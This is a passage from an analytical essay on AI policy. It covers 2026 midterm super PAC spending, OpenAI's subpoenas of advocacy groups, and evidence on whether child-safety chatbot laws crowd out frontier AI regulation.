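| Scott Singer, Republican | Florida 25th district | Public First for | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | California 11th district | Public First for | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Colorado 8th district | Public First for | Won |
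| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican | Texas 35th district | Public First for | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Public First for | Won |

Most of these results come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics. Leading the Future's largest general-election spending was in support of Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in the FEC record.

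Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress. His win is hard to credit to Public First because the candidates' party explains the results better than their funders do. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The Democrats Public First supported in the general election won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks supported opposing candidates, the Democrat Leading the Future supported won.

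Other groups had better records. Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, which tried to make AI-industry money unpopular with voters, together opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most of these candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future's network alone is $37.6 million, so the trackers clearly count differently. On any of these figures, the groups that wanted more regulation at least matched the industry's spending.

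Voters cared about AI, but often because of data centres, which neither network had made its main subject. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people named corruption or the cost of living, and the question combined AI with data centres, so the poll does not show how many were thinking about children or catastrophic risk. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few votes but that the new Congress makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

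### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, before Public First existed, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for information) to Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and several other small groups that had criticised its move towards a for-profit structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* summarises the dispute. Ann O'Leary, speaking for OpenAI, wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors".

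The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her organisation respected OpenAI and wanted "its mission to succeed". Her colleague Nathan Calvin thought OpenAI could not believe that people "actually care about this". OpenAI's case against CANI relied partly on the fact that its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

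O'Leary's question was fair to ask of any campaign. A rival that funds a critic may want a rule that hurts OpenAI, much as Yandle's bootleggers wanted bars closed. But OpenAI offered no good evidence in these exchanges that a competitor was behind Encode. A legal demand is also a far heavier burden for a small organisation than for OpenAI, so other groups might reasonably decide to criticise a different company or none at all.

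Within months, a competitor, Anthropic, did begin funding advocacy on a large scale. It gave its first $20 million to Public First Action and announced the gift publicly. The gift does not support the claim about Encode, a separate group that had worked on deepfakes and frontier rules for years.

### Research on how companies influence regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of how this might happen with AI, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

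The experts feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The last is close to crowding out. The interviews can help decide where to look, but they record what 17 people believed and cannot show how often any of these outcomes occurs. They also predate the super PACs.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can avoid or weaken regulation by using technical measures they present as protecting privacy, reducing bias or making AI safe. For example, a company might point to its own safety tests as a reason for government to rely on voluntary standards. The paper analyses examples, so it shows that the tactic is available and plausible but not how many officials it has persuaded. SB 53 is a partial counterexample because it made the companies' voluntary frameworks compulsory.

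The most detailed evidence comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Before making a rule, US federal agencies usually publish a proposal or a request for information and invite written comments. If companies controlled regulators by supplying most of the expertise, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters'. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 of these notices about AI, used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared types of commenter.

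In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

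Citing one's own work was common among all types of commenter, and 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of it. The researchers' table shows that 40 per cent of the works universities cited were their own, against 16 per cent for businesses, although the researchers suggest in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, which had not yet been through peer review and made up 64 per cent of their self-citations.

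The study is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm regulators with research through public comments. It shows much less about their overall influence, because they can also lobby in private, testify to Congress and fund campaigns. Counting citations also does not measure their quality or whether officials read them. The study excluded attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so a bereaved parent's one-page letter would not appear in the results. It sorted comments by author and sources cited, not by the risk discussed, so the data cannot show whether agencies received more evidence about children or about frontier models.

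## Surveys, experiments and counts of laws as tests of crowding out

The legislative histories explain why particular bills lost a clause or a hearing, but each covers only a few decisions. Experiments can test more generally whether reading about one AI risk makes people care less about another, and researchers can compare how many bills legislators introduce and pass on each subject.

The best experiment on AI found no consistent distraction, but it tested whether frontier risks displace other concerns, not whether cases involving children displace frontier risks. There are many more laws on deepfakes and chatbots than on frontier models, but this gap is much weaker evidence of crowding out than it looks.

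### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of AI safety campaigns often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

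Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks and a third only about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

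The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, with the P value in brackets. The P value is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing many at once makes false positives more likely.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
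|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
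| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines about catastrophe made participants think AI was more capable of causing one. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The only result suggesting distraction comes from Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower (adjusted P = 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The drop did not reappear when Study 3 repeated the question, and Study 3's estimate deserves more weight because it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Study 2 was the only one with British participants, so the drop could be real in Britain and absent in the United States, but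 chance is a simpler explanation.

A vivid harm that has already happened might distract people from an abstract future harm more easily than the reverse, so results for one direction may not apply to the other. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a story about a child harmed by a chatbot lowers concern about biological weapons or loss of control.

Hoes and Gilardi have already collected much of the data needed for a first test, since one of their groups read only about immediate risks and everyone in Study 3 rated existential ones. Their article plots every group's ratings but analyzes only the effects of the existential headlines. The data are in a public archive, so another researcher could check whether reading about immediate risks changed the ratings of existential ones. This would test the effect of reading about immediate risks in general, not about identifiable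 victims.

The experiments also measured public opinion, not legislators' decisions. Survey respondents can be very worried about everything, but a committee chair has to choose what to hear, as Ted Cruz did when he called off the Senate session on the frontier bill. Reading five headlines once also influences people much less than months of news coverage.

Participants could also support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and those in Study 2 said how far they supported AI governance and policies. The article bases its conclusion on capability, likelihood and impact, and its main text gives no results for the petition or for policy support. It therefore shows that people stayed worried about present harms, but not whether they stayed willing to support laws against them.

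### One victim or many

The idea that children's cases crowd out frontier risks usually relies on the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to help a particular person more readily than an anonymous or statistical one. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people were more willing to help once the victim had been chosen, even if they were given no name, photograph or other personal details. In one experiment, people gave more towards housing a family if the charity had already picked the family from a list than if it had yet to pick one. Neither group was told which family it was.

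Later experiments added victims' names, ages and pictures. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic also taught people that donors give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. Those people then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones. If the same happened in politics, telling legislators that they overvalue named children might reduce support for a chatbot bill without increasing support for a frontier AI bill.

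Much of this research has not held up well. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. In the largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same experiments, found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results, and estimated the true correlation at about 0.002.

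Maier and colleagues also repeated the 2007 experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as a failed replication. Whether the victim was identifiable explained at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in their results.

Another well-known experiment, by Kogut and Ritov (2005), found that names and pictures made people more willing to give when there was one sick child but not when there were eight. Researchers repeated it with 1,835 Americans, asking how much of $5 they would donate towards a life-saving drug. They detected no effect of the number of children, of names and pictures, or of the combination on the amount people would give or how upset they felt.

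For legislation, support for a policy matters more than willingness to donate. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. They noted that earlier studies of emotions and donations had generally found a single victim more effective, while studies of policy support had found the opposite. If the earlier policy studies are right, Adam Raine's story would have been a less effective argument for a chatbot law than figures on how many teenagers use chatbots.

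The experiments and the histories of the chatbot law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Elliston Berry and Adam Raine's father both testified to the Senate, and families like theirs attract reporters, return when a bill fails, and make it embarrassing to vote no. The experiments showed people a photograph while they decided what to do with $5, which tests none of these effects. The failed replications are good evidence that voters don't automatically care more about a victim with a name, but much weaker evidence that victims and their families are ineffective campaigners.

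The 2003 experiments may be more relevant to frontier risks than the later ones, because nobody can yet identify the future victims of an engineered pandemic. The two replications varied the names, pictures and numbers of victims, but not whether the victims had already been determined. All these experiments compared ways of presenting a single cause, however, so none asked people to choose between protecting a child from a chatbot and protecting a population from a biological weapon.

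### The finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry", a theory from climate research, comes closer to that choice. It holds that people have a limited capacity to worry, so when one threat grows they become less concerned about others. This is roughly the carrying capacity that Hilgartner and Bosk attributed to newspapers and legislatures, applied to individuals.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a natural test, because a frightening new threat appeared while climate change remained as serious as before. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to media coverage of it fell during the pandemic. The review also cites a study that found less climate worry during armed conflicts, but it describes the evidence for the theory as mixed.

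The best evidence against crowding out comes from Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, so a change in who answered cannot explain their results. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. But with only two surveys, they could have missed a dip that lasted a few weeks at the start of the pandemic.

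These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can stay concerned about a subject while talking about it less. Crowding out may therefore affect attention but not concern. Attention may matter more for lawmaking, because legislators hear about whatever is on constituents' minds that month, and a concern that people report only in surveys puts little pressure on anyone.

Worry seems to be linked to support for government action. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people perceived the pandemic and climate change, found that those who saw a greater threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it. This held for both risks after the researchers adjusted for political orientation and other differences. The study does not establish that worry caused the support.

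AI also differs from the climate comparison because its immediate and existential risks involve the same technology and often the same companies. A parent alarmed about a chatbot might become more suspicious of OpenAI in general, and so readier to believe warnings about its most advanced models. Hoes and Gilardi found a hint of spillover in the other direction. In Study 1, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. The increase in Study 3 was smaller and not significant after adjustment. The evidence for spillover is thus about as weak as the evidence for distraction.

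### The distraction argument and its critics

The journal *Nature* made the best-known version of the distraction argument in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Like most versions, it appeared as commentary, with many of the steps left unstated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, filled them in:

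1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

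The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues considered whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the funding and the alarm about existential risk. Executives were also prominent in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about present harms. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline because it produced inaccurate and biased pictures.

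As evidence about politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cited Governor Newsom, who signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. This is a good reply to the claim that extreme risks displace present ones. It doesn't rule out the opposite, that present risks displace extreme ones, because a governor who let deepfakes displace frontier models would have made the same decisions. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 are better evidence of why he vetoed it.

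They also accepted that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do little about a system that escapes control. Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause on the most advanced systems. His affiliation is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but most of their objections rest on publicly available facts.

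A similar argument has also been useful to Meta. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted attention to go to current problems instead of speculative ones. The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction suits technology companies, but Meta had good reason to prefer other topics because it has fought rules on advanced models, as it did over the EU's Code of Practice.

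In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price challenged the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Since leading scientists disagree about catastrophic AI risk, Price thinks anyone who wants to set it aside must meet a very high standard of proof.

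An obvious objection is that a terrible enough imaginary disaster could then justify almost any precaution. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics who reject those estimates will not be persuaded, but they would then be disputing the size of the risk, not whether attention to it is a distraction.

Price also asked why people could not care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. This answers critics who want researchers and journalists to stop discussing extreme risks, but it is less helpful to a committee with time for only one more bill. Price acknowledged that time and money are limited and recommended a "joined-up approach". That might mean one agency or one law covering both subjects, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the budget between them.

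Another response is that present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the social and political effects of existing systems could worsen other existential risks, including those that do not come from AI. On this view, some laws about present harms also reduce extreme risks. The paper proposed mechanisms but did not estimate the size of their effects. A law that limits chatbots' romantic role-play with teenagers may be well worth passing, but it probably does very little to reduce risks such as pandemics.

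### Counting bills and laws

The figures for all state AI bills and for deepfakes in 2025 come from two reports by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, *2025 State of State AI Policy* and *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). The total number of bills for 2026 comes from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. The numbers of chatbot and frontier laws, and the total number of laws for 2026, come from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), which uses a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

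The remaining figures come from two publications by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *The State of State AI* (2025) sorts the 2025 bills by subject, and the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) follows chatbot bills.

| Subject | State bills, 2025 | State laws, 2025 | State bills, 2026 | State laws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1,208 | 144 | More than 1,500 | 109 by 1 July |
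| Deepfakes, mostly sexual | 301 by mid-year | 67 | No comparable count | No comparable count |
| Chatbots | 3.8% of the Forum's sample | 2 on companion chatbots | About 126 | 14 by 1 July on companion chatbots and similar products |
| Frontier models | 2.9% of the Forum's sample | 2 | Bills in a handful of states | 1, in Illinois |

Subtracting one cell from another gives only a rough comparison, because the organisations define their subjects differently. MultiState's total includes driverless cars and facial recognition, while the Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect private companies' use or development of AI, and found 210 in 2025. New York University counted 159 AI laws that year, while MultiState counted 144. Even MultiState's figure for deepfake laws fell from 68 to 65 and then rose to 67 during 2025. Laws do not usually disappear within a few months, so the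 firm must have reclassified some.

The chatbot figures vary too. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found twelve states with companion chatbot laws in September, including the two that had passed them in 2025. That implies ten new ones in 2026, whereas Brennen counted fourteen.

Some comparisons hold up despite these problems. In 2025, chatbots and frontier models each accounted for a few per cent of the Future of Privacy Forum's sample, and each produced two laws, in California and New York. The gap between the two subjects opened in 2026, when chatbot bills spread to 37 states. Fourteen of those bills had become law by July, eight in states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers and six in states where Democrats did.

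Deepfakes, by contrast, led from the start, and their bills passed more easily. More than a fifth of the deepfake bills of 2025 became law, against about 12 per cent of all AI bills. MultiState called sexual deepfakes an easy target for state legislators. Chatbot bills, which also have children as recognisable victims, passed about half as often in 2026, with 14 laws from roughly 126 bills, or about 11 per cent. That was still higher than the rate for all AI bills, about 7 per cent of which had become law by July.

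Deepfake bills have probably succeeded partly because most deepfake laws punish the people who make or share the images, not AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) analyzed the 136 laws the firm had counted by November and found that 110 placed no specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. The firm classed only two of the other 26 as dealing with sexual deepfakes. The count of 65 deepfake laws is therefore a poor measure of how many demands legislators had made of AI companies on this subject, while a frontier law consists almost entirely of such demands.

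Congress has passed too few AI laws for this kind of count. By mid-2026, its only major AI-specific law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which imposed few requirements on AI developers. It had passed no comparable law on chatbots or frontier models.

### Why fourteen laws to one does not show displacement

Counts of enacted laws are not enough to establish whether chatbots crowded out frontier models in the states. In 2026, states passed fourteen chatbot laws and one frontier law, in Illinois. The number of frontier laws displaced is the number that would have passed without the chatbot bills, minus the one that did. If states would have passed five, chatbots displaced four, and if they would have passed only one, chatbots displaced none. The number of chatbot laws that passed is not part of this calculation.

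The result therefore depends on how many frontier laws states would have passed without the chatbot bills. Nobody observed that number, but there are reasons to think it was small. States passed only two frontier laws in 2025, before the wave of chatbot bills. Frontier laws also cover only a few companies, which can publish one safety framework for the whole country, so a fourth or fifth state would gain less by adding its own law. Engine reported that OpenAI, when it endorsed the Illinois bill, described this as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. States have more reason to pass their own chatbot laws, because each wants its own attorney general to be able to protect local children.

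The federal government may also have affected both numbers. Trump's December 2025 order exempted child safety laws, but not frontier safety laws, from the state laws he wanted Congress to override. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards subjects less likely to be overridden, although he expected children and data centres to attract a lot of attention anyway. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. But whether a state held back did not clearly depend on its party or on how much federal broadband money it stood to lose. If the order did discourage frontier bills, that effect came from the threat of federal action, not from crowding out by chatbot bills.

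Comparing states is a better test than comparing totals. If chatbot laws displaced frontier laws, states with the former should be less likely to have the latter. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois. Two of them are among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues found to have companion chatbot laws:

| | Has a frontier law | Has no frontier law |
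|---|---|---|
| Has a companion chatbot law | 2 | 10 |
| Has no companion chatbot law | 1 | 37 |

About 17 per cent of the states with a chatbot law have a frontier law, against under 3 per cent of the others. Displacement predicts the opposite, but this is not good evidence of support building either, because the only states with both laws, California and New York, are large, run by Democrats and active on almost every kind of AI law. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release from a technology trade association, names all three frontier states and Massachusetts among the most active on AI guardrails. Without California and New York, only Illinois has a frontier law, so the table has almost nothing left to compare.

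A count that gives each law one subject can miss provisions on other subjects. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which Tobey and colleagues list as a companion chatbot law, also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. That protection is the only provision it shares with the Californian and New York frontier laws, and it leaves out their risk assessments and incident reports. Such a count would record a chatbot law and no frontier law. Finding out whether the chatbot rules helped the whistleblower clause pass would require examining Connecticut's drafts and votes, which no national count includes.

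Changes over time do not settle whether attention to some AI risks crowds out others. State AI bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 634 to 1,208 by MultiState's count, and laws rose from 99 to 144, so states were able to take up more AI subjects at once. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reported early in the year that legislators were paying more attention to both chatbots and frontier models. Crowding out became more plausible later that year, because by July states had passed slightly fewer AI laws than at the same point in 2025 (109 against 121). Since many more of those laws were about chatbots, states must have passed fewer on other subjects.

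Broad protection against discrimination by AI was the clearest loser, and Brennen described its decline as close to total collapse. In the most striking case, Colorado's governor signed a bill in May 2026 that replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before it had taken effect. The bill removed the duty of care, impact assessments and risk management programmes, and kept mainly notice and disclosure requirements. Colorado enacted a law on companion chatbots the same year.

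Colorado would probably have replaced its 2024 Act even if nobody there had proposed a chatbot bill. The state had already postponed the Act in 2025, before the wave of chatbot bills. A federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined then challenged the Act, and a court paused its enforcement. A chart of laws by subject would leave out this history and make the change look like a swap of one vulnerable group for another.
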